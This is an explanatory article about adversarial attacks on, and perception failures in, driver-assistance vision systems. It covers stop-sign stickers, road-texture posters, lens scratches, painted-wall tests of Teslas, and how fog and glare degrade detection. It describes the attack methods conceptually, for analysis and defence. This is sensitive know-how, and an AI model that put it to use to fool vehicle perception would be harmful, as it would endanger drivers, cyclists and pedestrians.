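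Wang's group tested three hiding attacks whose printed patterns had already transferred from one research network to another: the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, those of Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack abbreviated FTE. Nobody had published the code for any of them, so the group rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. On the networks used to compute them, the rebuilt versions hid signs 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% for the originals. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

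An attacker can't compute a pattern directly on a secret network, so the researchers used two public ones, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They computed each attack on both, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. Five functions, three attacks and two source networks give 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times. They drove towards the signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

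An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would need it. For a stop sign, this meant before the car reached it. For a speed limit sign, it meant as the car passed, because the cars displayed a new limit only once it applied. All five functions displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

| Attack | Published success on other research networks | Success on the cars, computed on YOLOv5 | Success on the cars, computed on Faster R-CNN |
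|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 0 of 15 runs | 3 of 15 runs |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 3 of 15 runs | 0 of 15 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 15 runs | 0 of 15 runs |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and two worked in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers was 51.6%. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that recognized both kinds of sign. That car still displayed the speed limit sign under all six attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that carmakers may tune accuracy separately for different signs.

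One model missed the stop sign every time with either of two stickers, and the other three models displayed every sign, so the 6.67% is not the risk to any particular car. An attacker who rented the vulnerable model could find out in advance which sticker works. The researchers reported the weakness to the car's manufacturer.

Success on research networks was also a poor predictor of success on the cars. FTE failed in all 30 runs, although it had the highest published success rate and its creators had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car with it. Eykholt's stickers had the lowest published rate but produced one of the two reliable attacks.

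Three runs are too few to establish a success rate for any one combination. An attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true rate well below 100%. The 84 failures across 28 combinations are stronger evidence that these attacks rarely work on cars on sale.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, but the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands.

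### Signs that the cars remembered

While investigating the low success rate, the researchers found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. They parked each car facing a sign, showed the sign for 1 or 3 seconds, and hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, even after a minute. These cars kept a stop sign on the display until they had passed the spot, or switched to the new speed limit on reaching it. The fourth car, which recognized only stop signs, no longer had the sign in memory at the first check, after 20 seconds.

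An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within about 3 seconds of last detecting it. These cars instead stored each sign's type and location until they had driven past it. The design makes sense for a real sign, which still applies when a lorry blocks the view.

Memory affects hiding and appearing attacks in opposite ways. Suppose a car has n moments during its approach when it could detect a sign and store it. A hiding attack has to succeed at all of them, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. If the moments are independent, and the attacks succeed at moment i with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, the chances of success over the whole approach are

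hiding = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

appearing = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten moments has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of working at all ten, which it must do to succeed. An appearing attack has to work only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of success. When both attacks are equally likely to work at each moment, hiding is never easier than appearing. Wang and colleagues calculate that the gap between their overall success rates can reach 93.8 percentage points or more. Five moments at 50% each produce this gap, with a success rate of 3.1% for hiding and 96.9% for appearing.

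Earlier studies usually averaged an attack's success over many frames or several stretches of road. If a sticker hides a sign for the first half of an approach and then fails, the average is 50%, but a car that remembers signs still displays the sign every time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published attacks that hide signs to account for this memory, some that had scored between 50% and 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the network.

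An attack can also improve substantially at each moment and still usually fail overall. Raising the success rate at each of ten moments from 50% to 70% raises the overall chance of hiding the sign only from 0.1% to 2.8%.

### How far the arithmetic can be trusted

Successive views of the same sign are not independent. A sticker that fools a detector at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19, because the two images are nearly the same. If each attack either worked at all ten moments or failed at all ten, the hiding attack in the example would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%, so the hiding attack would become the more successful of the two. If the hiding attack always failed at least once during the approach, it would never succeed overall. The figures of 35% and 65% are one case between these extremes.

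A hiding attack's success rate over the whole approach can be no higher than its rate at its worst distance, and an appearing attack's can be no lower than its rate at its best distance. These limits hold whether or not results at different distances are independent. Zhao and colleagues' stop-sign stickers worked less often at close range than from far away, so their success at close range matters more. A car may not store a false sign that appears for only one frame, and the shortest display in the memory experiment was one second.

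The slow speed on the roof probably made the sign easier for the cars to detect. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. If a car gets one independent chance to detect the sign every two seconds, it gets 11 chances at the slower speed and two at the faster one. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance would then succeed in 31% of slow approaches and 81% of fast ones. Motion blur and vibration might change both numbers, and measuring their effect would require a test at road speed.

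Wang and colleagues describe memory as a possible major factor in the low success rate, but their results show that it can't be the whole explanation. The car without memory displayed the stop sign under all six attacks, and the car that missed it had memory. To hide a sign from that car, a sticker had to keep the sign out of memory for the whole 22-second approach, three times in a row. The published success rates also lead to the wrong prediction. Applied to ten independent moments, those rates imply a 34% chance that FTE would hide a sign and almost no chance for the other two attacks. Differences between the carmakers' networks and the public ones probably mattered at least as much as memory.

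The roof tests did not include appearing attacks, which should be easier against a system that remembers signs. One of the six earlier studies, from 2024, tried such an attack on one Tesla model. A carmaker could make false signs harder to plant by requiring the system to detect a sign for longer before storing it, with the usual tradeoff that it would miss more real signs.

The tests did not measure confidence. Once a car has stored a sign, its display does not show whether the car detected the sign with high or marginal confidence.

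### Stronger attacks, tested on research networks

Newer papers describe attacks that are harder to notice or that transfer better. Their success figures come from tests on public networks and recorded images. Tests like these had overstated the effect of stickers on the cars on the roof.

Wang, He and colleagues showed that flat pictures of vehicles on the road can cause false detections. They used those pictures as a comparison for their own attack, AdvRoad, which they published in November 2025. AdvRoad produces 2-by-4-metre posters that look like ordinary road surface but trigger false vehicle detections. An earlier computer-generated poster had also worked, but it was conspicuous, and engineers could have trained a detector to ignore it because it was a single design.

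AdvRoad uses a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a poster. A second network learns to distinguish the posters from more than 2,000 pieces of real road photographed by drone. Training adjusts the generator so that its posters pass as road and, on average across many scenes and positions, make the detector report a vehicle. The attacker then keeps the generator fixed and adjusts the random numbers to suit one scene.

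The researchers rendered AdvRoad's computed posters into recorded driving scenes, 7 to 10 metres from the car, and made 2,000 attempts on each of six detectors. The detectors reported a vehicle within 2 metres of the poster's centre in 37% to 63% of attempts. Posters with random patterns had this effect in at most 8% of attempts. On one detector, the AdvRoad poster worked only slightly more often than a plain picture of a vehicle (49% against 45%). When the limit was half a metre, the AdvRoad posters worked in 8% to 29% of attempts.

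As with the vehicle pictures, a detection counted if its confidence score was above 0.1, so these figures don't measure how often the detector was confidently wrong. A car with a higher threshold would discard some of the false vehicles. At 40 mph, a car crosses the 3 metres between the nearest and farthest test positions in about five frames, one too few for a tracker that waits for six. At lower speeds, or if the poster also works at other distances, the false vehicle would last long enough. The researchers also report physical tests, but computing the posters requires gradients from a detector, which carmakers do not release.

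Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on transfer in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, AdvAD, computes one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and keeps adjusting how much each network counts, so that the patch does not depend on the quirks of either one. They also blank out random parts of the patch while computing it, which spreads its effect over the whole surface.

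Researchers pasted the AdvAD patch onto objects in a standard collection of everyday photographs and tested it on SSD, a detector they had not used to compute it. SSD's average precision was 56.9 with a plain grey patch and 32.1 with AdvAD. The best earlier patch in the comparison lowered it to 37.5, so AdvAD transferred modestly better. A patch computed on YOLOv5 and SSD lowered SSD's precision to 21.0, so knowing the target still helped a great deal.

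Zhu and colleagues also placed patches on the backs and sides of trucks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and filmed printed patches in real scenes with vehicles and people. They show example images from both sets of tests and report high success in the physical ones, but give no success rates for either. None of the tests involved a car that people can buy.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attack on the camera instead of the road, in which small scratches on the lens or its protective cover alter the distances a network estimates. A scratch scatters light from a bright, compact source, such as a headlight or the sun's reflection on a car body, into a streak across the image. Networks that estimate depth from a single image rely on outlines, contrast and the point where an object meets the ground, and the streak disturbs all of these. The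 image looks normal unless there is a bright source in the right place, whereas a sticker on the lens shows up in every frame.

The attacker chooses the position and shape of the scratches using a similar network and typical driving footage, then needs a few minutes alone with the parked car. In recorded driving scenes, the scratches made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or up to 36% farther away. Tests with real cameras behind scratched acrylic and glass also produced depth errors well beyond normal variation.

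He and colleagues studied the distance estimates but not how a car would respond to them. If an obstacle is 30 metres and two seconds away, an estimate 36% too long puts it at about 41 metres, or 2.7 seconds, and the car brakes late. But if the software calculates the closing speed from the same estimates, and the error stays at 36%, the speed is also 36% too high and the estimated time is still two seconds. The scratches are more dangerous when the speed comes from another source, or when the streak appears and disappears during the approach.

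### Ordinary speed signs in Belgium

A car can also display the wrong speed limit when nobody has touched the sign. In a Belgian test, Tesla's Full Self-Driving system showed its driver the wrong limit in 90% of the 30 km/h zones, according to *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, November 2026). The road-safety group johanna.be published the study on 24 September and summarized it in *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the group covered about 400 kilometres over three days in July.

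In the Brussels region, the car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested, averaging 44 km/h when it did. In residential zones with a limit of 20 km/h, it drove too fast in 42% of cases. It did not display the correct limit in any of six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists, and it repeatedly tried to overtake them. Landymore writes that the car cruised through the 30 km/h zones at 50 km/h, but according to johanna.be's summary, 50 was the limit shown on the display.

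In many cases the car correctly recognized the 30 km/h sign but then reported a limit of 50 to the driver, so headlines that described it as misreading signs were not quite accurate. The error arose after detection, in the software that decides which limit applies. A zone sign stands only at the entrance but covers every street inside, so the software may have dropped the limit too early by treating it like an ordinary sign. Map data could also have overridden the sign. Better calibration of the sign detector would not correct either fault.

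The display is stronger evidence of an error than the speeding. Tesla explains in *Article 39*, a page that supports its requests for exemptions, that the system will sometimes exceed the detected limit to suit the surrounding traffic. That could account for some of the 44 km/h, but not for the displayed limit of 50.

The Belgian figures and the 6.67% from the car-park roof measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Johanna.be campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested one maker's system, and chose the kinds of street that concern it most. The comparison is still useful because every car on the roof displayed every unaltered sign. That test used a single sign on an empty deck, so it measured whether a car could recognize the sign. On a street, the car must also know where the limit begins and ends. After 100 days with a self-driving car on the road, the University of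 Queensland (2026) recommends more consistent signs and reliable speed-limit information, which would help cars know where a limit applies but would not prevent sticker attacks.

The Flemish transport ministry told Reuters that the driver "remains 100% responsible" and must be ready to step in. A driver who had missed the sign at the entrance to a zone would look to the display for the limit, but the display was wrong in nine zones out of ten.

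## 2025: the painted wall test and why a flat picture can pass for a road

The Belgian errors arose after the car had recognized a sign. Mark Rober's painted wall test checked a more basic ability, whether a car with only cameras can tell that a large solid object is blocking the road. The wall carried an ordinary photograph of a road, with no computed adversarial pattern. This reversed the situation in *Phantom of the ADAS*, where a flat picture on an open road passed for a pedestrian.

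### Six tests and a foam wall

Rober's video, *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?*, compares a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot with a Lexus SUV fitted with a lidar made by Luminar. Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* (2025) describes the Lexus as a prototype based on the RX model. The first five tests used a child-sized dummy in the road. Gizmodo's *Tesla’s Self-Driving Fails the Wile E. Coyote Test* (2025) reports that the Tesla failed three of the six tests and the Lexus passed them all.

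| Test | Tesla on Autopilot | Lexus with lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy standing still | Stopped | Stopped |
| Dummy running out at the last second | Stopped | Stopped |
| Dummy behind bright lights | Stopped | Stopped |
| Dummy in thick fog | Hit it | Stopped |
| Dummy in heavy rain | Hit it | Stopped |
| Painted wall | Hit it | Stopped |

The wall was foamboard covered with fabric printed with a photograph that matched the road, according to Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #136* (2025). The Tesla went through it at about 40 mph. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* (George, 2025) quotes Rober as saying the car did so "without even a slight tap on the brakes".

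Before the six tests, Rober drove at the dummy with Autopilot off, leaving only the automatic emergency braking to react. The car hit the dummy at 40 mph (SlashGear, *Tesla Goes Up Against A Road Runner-Style Painted Wall*, 2025). It stopped only when Rober repeated the run with Autopilot on. The emergency braking therefore could not be relied on even for an obstacle in plain view.

Nobody measured the Tesla's confidence in any of these runs. In the wall test, the system may have registered only open road, which would leave no wrong detection to score.

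### The objections and Rober's replies

The video passed 10 million views in two days, and many viewers accused Rober of faking the test. *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird* (Hawkins, 2025) goes through the accusations one by one. Some are relevant to what the car did and others only to Rober's credibility.

Critics complained most that Rober had used Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, when the company also sold Full Self-Driving. Electrek's *Everyone’s missing the point of the Tesla Vision vs. LiDAR Wile E Coyote video* (2025) points out that the video's opening line says the car was on Autopilot. However, the video's title calls the car self-driving, which neither vehicle was. Brad Templeton (2025), who writes about driverless cars, argued that nobody should expect a driver assistance system like Autopilot to handle such a scene, and that Rober should have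 said so and then tested the best system available.

Hawkins answered that both systems rely on the same cameras, and Electrek pointed out that far more Teslas have Autopilot. Rober later called the difference "insignificant", according to Shop4Tesla, a seller of Tesla accessories. But different networks can produce different outputs from the same images, so sharing cameras doesn't show that the two systems would perform alike. Templeton's objection is a good reason not to treat the video as a test of the best that cameras can do, but it matters less for the many owners whose cars run Autopilot.

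Other critics said that Autopilot wasn't on. Just before the crash, the car's display in the published video lacks the coloured lines that indicate an active system. Rober then posted longer footage, in which Autopilot is on a few seconds before the impact and switches off just before it. Tangermann's *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* (2025) quotes his accompanying message: "Not sure why it disengages 17 frames before hitting the wall". Rober added that his feet had touched neither pedal. Some Tesla supporters suspected that his hands on the steering wheel had switched the system off. His statement about the pedals doesn't rule that out.

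Whatever the cause, Autopilot switched off too late to explain the crash. At 24 frames per second, a slow rate for video, 17 frames last 0.7 seconds, and a car at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) covers less than 13 metres in that time. At a higher frame rate, the distance would be shorter still. With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs

v² / (2a) = 17.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 23 metres

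to stop. Autopilot was therefore still in control when the car passed the last point at which it could have avoided the wall.

The late switch-off wasn't new either. Hawkins recalls that NHTSA found Autopilot giving up control less than a second before impact in 16 crashes with parked emergency vehicles. The agency found no evidence that Tesla designed it this way to avoid blame, as some people suspect, and Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on within the previous five seconds. In Rober's case, the system may have been reacting to the wall at last, or to the driver's hands, but we can't tell which from the footage.

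*Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025), from the Tesla enthusiast site Tesla Oracle, makes a better objection about timing, which is that Rober accelerated by hand and engaged Autopilot too close to the wall for it to react. If "a few seconds" means three, the car was about 54 metres from the wall and had about 31 metres in which to detect it before it had to brake. If it means two, the car had only 13 metres, or less than three quarters of a second. A longer approach would have removed the doubt. The article also notes that Rober did not show which computer or software version the car had, so nobody can repeat his test exactly.

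The number of runs is also unclear. Rober engages Autopilot at 39 mph in the published video and at 42 mph in the longer footage, and he confirmed that the video combines different takes. Hawkins finds this unsurprising for a YouTube production. But the video can't yield a failure rate, because viewers don't know whether any other takes ended differently. The cartoon-shaped hole the car left suggests that someone had cut the foam in advance. That would have made the crash look better on camera but would not have stopped the car from braking.

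Critics could point to Luminar's part in the test as a possible source of bias. The company lent the Lexus and promoted the video on its website before taking the promotion down, and its share price rose 65% in the week after the release. Rober's notes to the video thank Luminar for the car and state that he received no compensation, but the company still had an interest in a good result. The test also compared a sensor maker's prototype with a car on sale, and the prototype's six successful stops don't show how often it would brake unnecessarily on an ordinary road.

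None of these objections is a convincing reason to think the Tesla would have stopped if Rober had run the test properly. But they do limit the result to one car with unknown software, in a small and unknown number of runs.

### A second wall and two more Teslas

Later in March 2025, another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, built a similar wall on a closed course and tested two Teslas with Full Self-Driving on. According to Tesla North's *Tesla's FSD 13 Faces Mark Rober Wall Test* (2025), Paul has worked with Teslas in the collision industry for nearly a decade. He had no obvious wish to embarrass the company. A truck supported the wall from behind, so driving through it would have wrecked the car.

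Paul first tested a 2022 Model Y with Tesla's Hardware 3 computer and version 12.5.4.2 of Full Self-Driving. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that he made several attempts and had to brake by hand every time. TechEBlog's *Kyle Paul Tesla Cybertruck FSD Mark Rober Fake Wall* adds that the wall barely registered on the car's screen until the car was within a few feet.

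Paul stopped this car before it hit the wall, although some reports state that it, too, drove through. He was sure it would have done so because the display showed no obstacle, which is reasonable evidence, though weaker than a crash. He could brake in time because he knew about the wall and was looking for a failure. A driver who had come to trust the system would have had no warning.

Paul then borrowed a Cybertruck with Hardware 4, the next generation of computer and cameras, running version 13.2.8. The wall appeared on the screen early, and the truck stopped smoothly without help. He repeated the run several times with the same result.

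The Model Y's failures support Rober's video, although Tesla enthusiasts took Paul's test as a refutation of it. They answer the objection that only Autopilot would miss such a wall, at least for cars with the older hardware. The Cybertruck stopped without lidar, so cameras can supply enough information to detect a wall like Paul's.

It is hard to say what made the difference, because the two vehicles differed in almost everything that might matter. The newer cameras record finer detail, and Dnistran reports that the newer software can process their images at full resolution. Either change could make the weave of the fabric, a seam or the edge of the wall visible from further away. The software also changed between versions 12 and 13. The older car was not fully up to date, since version 12.6 was already available for it. Dnistran doubts that this mattered, but Tesla Oracle thinks the update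 might have helped.

The light was also different when Paul tested the Cybertruck, because it was nearly dusk. Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* (2025) mentions the different conditions as a possible influence on the result. A printed sky keeps its daytime colours while the real one darkens, so the edge of the picture becomes easier to see. Shadows can also reveal a flat surface. Tangermann's *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall* (2025) quotes Paul's remark, as the Model Y crept towards the wall, that it was "starting to see its own shadow on the wall".

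A taller vehicle's camera also sees the picture from the wrong height. A photograph taken from 1.4 metres above the road has its horizon 1.4 metres up the wall. If the camera sits 0.4 metres higher, the painted horizon appears below the real one on either side of the wall, and the apparent gap doubles each time the distance to the wall halves. Repeating the Cybertruck run did not separate these causes, because Paul would have needed to change one at a time, for example by driving both vehicles at the same hour.

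Paul's wall was also different from Rober's, and *People keep putting fake walls in front of Teslas* (2025) describes it as less convincing. The Model Y missed it anyway, and the Cybertruck, which detected it, might have missed a more convincing picture.

Tesla has since replaced its software. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* (2026) reports that version 14.3, for cars with Hardware 4, improves the handling of rare situations. No one appears to have published a wall test of that version, so its behaviour in front of a painted wall is unknown. Paul's failed runs are most relevant to cars with Hardware 3, many of which are still on the road.

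### Why a single frame can look like open road

In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) investigated which visual cues four published networks used to estimate distances in street scenes. They pasted cars into photographs and varied the cars' size and vertical position separately. The networks' distance estimates depended mainly on the cars' vertical position in the image and little on their size.

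Vertical position is a sensible clue on a flat road. If a level camera sits at height h and has a focal length of f, measured in pixels, a point on the road at distance Z appears

y = f·h / Z

pixels below the horizon. With a camera 1.4 metres high and a focal length of 1,200 pixels, f·h is 1,680. Road 80 metres away therefore appears 1,680 / 80 = 21 pixels below the horizon, and road 40 metres away appears 42 pixels below it. A network can learn to run the formula backwards and turn a position in the image into a distance. This works even for objects that were not in its training data, as long as they stand on the road.

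If a wall 40 metres ahead has a picture of the road painted on it, the point that represents road 80 metres away is 0.7 metres above the ground. That point also appears 21 pixels below the horizon, so the backwards formula gives 80 metres, twice the true distance. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the point lies on the road when it is actually on the wall.

Van Dijk and de Croon also found that the networks relied heavily on an object's outline, especially its bottom and side edges. Removing the middle of a pasted car made little difference. The bottom edge is useful because it shows where an obstacle meets the ground. On Rober's wall, the printed road continued the real one, so that edge was faint or missing.

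The picture also still looks like a road as the car approaches. The edges of a straight road form two lines in the image that meet at the horizon. The painted edges in a correctly placed picture fall on those same two lines from every distance, provided that the car stays in its lane and the camera is at the height from which the picture was taken. The lane looks right in every frame, so a network that processes each frame separately will make the same error however many frames it receives.

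A real photograph rarely lines up so well with the scene around it. If its horizon is slightly too high, the road seems to climb. The sides of the wall also hide part of the real scenery. Rober said in the video that people would notice such small inconsistencies and stop. That is plausible, but he did not test any drivers who were unaware of the wall.

### How motion gives the wall away

The painted point and the real one start at the same place in the image but separate as the car moves. Driving 10 metres cuts the distance to the real point, which is 80 metres away, by one eighth, and the distance to the painted point, which is 40 metres away, by a quarter. The table shows both points for a car travelling at 40 mph.

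| Distance driven | Time | Real road point, pixels below horizon | Painted point, pixels below horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 s | 21 | 21 |
| 10 m | 0.56 s | 24 | 28 |
| 17 m | 0.95 s | 27 | 37 |
| 20 m | 1.12 s | 28 | 42 |

The car needs about 23 metres to stop, so it must start braking after 17 metres. By then the two points are 10 pixels apart, which software can easily measure. If the system needs half a second to decide and apply the brakes, it must recognize the wall after about 8 metres, when the difference is only 3 pixels but still measurable. The car would have more time if it started comparing images before it was 40 metres away.

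Successive frames are too similar for this, because at 30 frames per second the painted point initially moves by about a third of a pixel between frames, and the real one by about a sixth. The system has to compare images several tenths of a second apart. It must also allow for the car's body tilting, because a tilt of a tenth of a degree shifts the whole image by about 2 pixels. Comparing the wall with scenery beside it removes most of that error, since the tilt moves both by nearly the same amount.

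If the system keeps using the single-image formula, it places the painted point 80 metres away at first, 60 metres away after the car has driven 10 metres, and 40 metres away after 20. The point seems to approach at twice the car's speed. Real road markings approach at the car's speed, so software could detect the contradiction by comparing its distance estimates with the speedometer. Software that treats the road surface as background would not normally make this comparison.

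Motion can also reveal the danger without any estimate of distance. Dividing a point's distance from the horizon in the image by the rate at which that distance grows gives the time until the car reaches the point:

time to contact = y / (change in y per second)

After 10 metres, the painted point is 28 pixels below the horizon and moving at about 16.7 pixels per second, which gives a time to contact of 1.7 seconds. The real point is 24 pixels below the horizon and moving at about 6.1 pixels per second, which gives 3.9 seconds. Every point on the wall gives 1.7 seconds, whether it shows asphalt, a tree or a cloud. On a real road, the times range from a moment for the asphalt in front of the bumper to minutes for distant hills. A large patch of the image with the same short time to contact is a strong sign of an upright surface, and the calculation doesn't require classifying that surface.

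Points near the centre of the picture, where the painted road vanishes, hardly move as the car approaches, so the best evidence comes from the edges. A tree painted 3 metres to one side starts 90 pixels from the centre and is 180 pixels from it after the car has driven 20 metres. A real tree that started at the same point in the image but 200 metres away would be only 100 pixels from the centre.

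The motion therefore contains enough information to stop the car, but a network has to learn to use it. Tesla's network takes in video, as Elluswamy explained, so it could in principle learn this. But training reduces errors on the recorded roads, where something that looks like asphalt almost always is asphalt. Appearance and motion agree in nearly every example, so the network has few chances to learn which to rely on when they conflict. The older Model Y's failures are consistent with a network that relied too much on appearance, but they don't prove that it did. The Cybertruck may have used motion, or it may have just detected the edge of the wall.

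### Tests with street art, screens and mirrors

The two wall videos involved three Teslas, and the testers had no access to the cars' software. Researchers have since measured the same kind of error in depth networks whose output they can read.

Nguyen, Xu and Huang built 3D-Mirage, a collection of 468 images of real illusions, such as street art that makes a flat pavement look like a pit. They marked the flat region in each image, so any bump or hollow that a network predicts there is an error. The networks they tested, large models meant to work on any kind of photograph, made such errors. The errors got worse when the researchers cropped away the surroundings, which suggests that the networks had been using the rest of the scene to correct for the illusion.

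Driving towards a wall has much the same effect as cropping the image. A wall 6 metres wide takes up 180 pixels of the image at 40 metres and 720 pixels at 10 metres. As the car gets closer, the image shows less of the surroundings that might expose the picture. The evidence from motion grows at the same time, but a system that judges single images cannot use it.

The same researchers retrained a network to predict flat surfaces in the marked regions and keep its original outputs everywhere else, so that it would still work on ordinary scenes. The method needs examples of illusions with the flat areas marked, and a fleet of cars will rarely have recorded any.

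Yao, Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of deceptive surfaces, including paintings on walls and floors, printed pictures, videos on screens, holograms and mirrors. Their dataset contains nearly 3,000 scenes and 200,000 images. Networks that estimate depth from one image tended to give the depth depicted in a picture instead of the depth of its flat surface. Networks that compare images from two cameras handled pictures better but made errors with mirrors. To reduce these errors, the researchers combined both kinds of estimate. They used a model trained on images and text to determine which is more reliable in each part of the image, based on general knowledge of what the scene contains.

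In *Stereo Anywhere*, Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues (2025) similarly combined a single-image network with a comparison between two cameras. To check that the single-image network would not mislead the combined system, they created MonoTrap, a set of scenes with perspective illusions chosen to fool such networks. In these scenes, the system relied on the comparison between the cameras. It relied more on the single image where that comparison failed, as with mirrors and transparent objects.

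These collections contain still scenes, so they measure how networks fail without motion cues. They can't provide a failure rate for cars, whose systems process video from several cameras. But networks from many research groups make the same mistake, which shows that Rober's result isn't peculiar to Tesla's software.

### What a second camera or a laser adds

For two cameras side by side, the shift of an object between their images, called disparity, is

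disparity = f·B / Z

where B is the distance between the cameras. With the same focal length of 1,200 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a point on the wall 40 metres away shifts by 9 pixels. Real road 80 metres away would shift by 4.5 pixels. The difference is there in the first pair of images, before the car has moved at all, and a detailed picture makes it easier to measure because it offers many points to match. With cameras only 0.1 metres apart, the shifts would be 3 and 1.5 pixels, so small errors in matching would matter more.

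This method fails on mirrors because the matching points belong to the reflection. If a mirror stands 10 metres ahead and reflects something 15 metres in front of it, the two cameras correctly measure 25 metres to the reflection but miss the mirror. Glass causes a similar error when the cameras match the scene behind it. A smooth white wall is difficult because it has few points to match. Estimating distance from motion has the same weaknesses, because it also depends on following visible points from one image to another.

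The picture made no difference to the lidar, which measured the distance to the foam directly. A pulse takes 267 billionths of a second to reach a wall 40 metres away and return. Without the wall, a pulse aimed at the road 80 metres away would take twice as long. Pulses sent at different heights all return from about the same distance, which indicates an upright surface.

Radar probably would not have caught this wall, because foam lets most radio waves through, although press coverage often grouped it with lidar as a sensor that would have. In Paul's test, radar might have detected the truck behind the picture. Tesla Oracle reports that a teardown of the newer hardware found a radar that Tesla was not yet using for driving. If that is right, the Cybertruck relied on its cameras when it stopped.

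### From a prank to ordinary obstacles

A painted wall is unlikely to threaten drivers on public roads. Someone would have to print a picture as wide as the road, match it to the scene and the light, and keep people from noticing it before a car arrived. PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025) raises the question of who would put up such a wall. Electrek considers the wall a joke and the other five tests the useful part of the video, though it adds that the fog and rain were far heavier than drivers usually meet.

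The wall is more informative as an extreme case of an obstacle that doesn't look like one. It was large, solid and still, and it stayed in view in good light for the whole approach, yet the older Teslas did not respond in time. Whether similar failures happen with ordinary obstacles depends on which clues those obstacles share with the wall.

Real obstacles such as a concrete wall or an overturned lorry usually have a visible edge where they meet the road. They often cast a shadow, and their surfaces rarely match the scene behind them. The builders of the painted walls tried to remove these clues, so a car that fails to stop for a painted wall may still stop reliably for a concrete one.

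The side of a high trailer is an exception, because its lower edge does not touch the road. Suppose a trailer stands across the road 40 metres ahead, with its underside 1.1 metres above the ground. In the image from a camera mounted 1.4 metres above the road, the lower edge appears 1,200 × 0.3 / 40 = 9 pixels below the horizon. A network that treated this edge as the point where the trailer meets the road would place the trailer about 187 metres away (1,680 / 9). The wheels do touch the road and could correct the error, but they may be far to one side. The published evidence does not show whether an error of this kind contributed to the crash at Williston, where a Tesla passed under a white trailer without braking.

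The Chinese-language article *媒體實測新款理想汽車的 AEB 煞車輔助系統* describes a test of the 2021 Li ONE, an SUV from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The car coped with the kind of plain white wall that, according to the article, Teslas had repeatedly failed to handle. But its emergency braking stopped for dummies only at about 30 to 50 km/h, although the maker promised 8 to 80 km/h.

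## 2024 to 2026: glare, reflective clothing and flashing lights, and whether the car notices

Drivers encounter darkness, fog and low sun far more often than painted walls. These conditions remove information from the camera image, so a detector misses more of what is there. Driving systems therefore need degradation detection, a component meant to detect when the images are too poor to rely on, so that the car can slow down or alert the driver in time. If this component fails, the system can mistake an image too poor to show a stopped car for an image of an empty road.

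### How much fog, snow and darkness hide from a detector

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) damaged the photographs in three standard collections in 15 ways, including blur, noise, snow and fog, at five strengths each. None of the detectors had trained on images damaged in these ways. On the simplest collection, Faster R-CNN's average precision, averaged over all 75 versions, was 60% of its score on the undamaged photographs. On street scenes, which contain many small objects, it fell from 36.4 to 12.2, only 33% of the original score.

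They also tested the detector on street scenes with realistic simulated fog. Fog weakens the contrast of an object at distance d by the factor

e^(−βd)

where β measures how dense the fog is. The table adds what this formula implies to the scores that Michaelis and colleagues measured.

| Fog density β, per metre | Contrast left at 100 metres | Distance at which 5% of contrast is left | Score kept, ordinary training | Score kept, with repainted images |
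|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 61% | 600 m | 83% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 300 m | 69% | 82% |
| 0.02 | 14% | 150 m | 51% | 72% |

The last column shows the results when the researchers also trained the detector on a copy of each image repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which discourages a network from relying on texture. This improved detection in fog, even though the detector had never trained on foggy images, and barely changed the score on clear ones.

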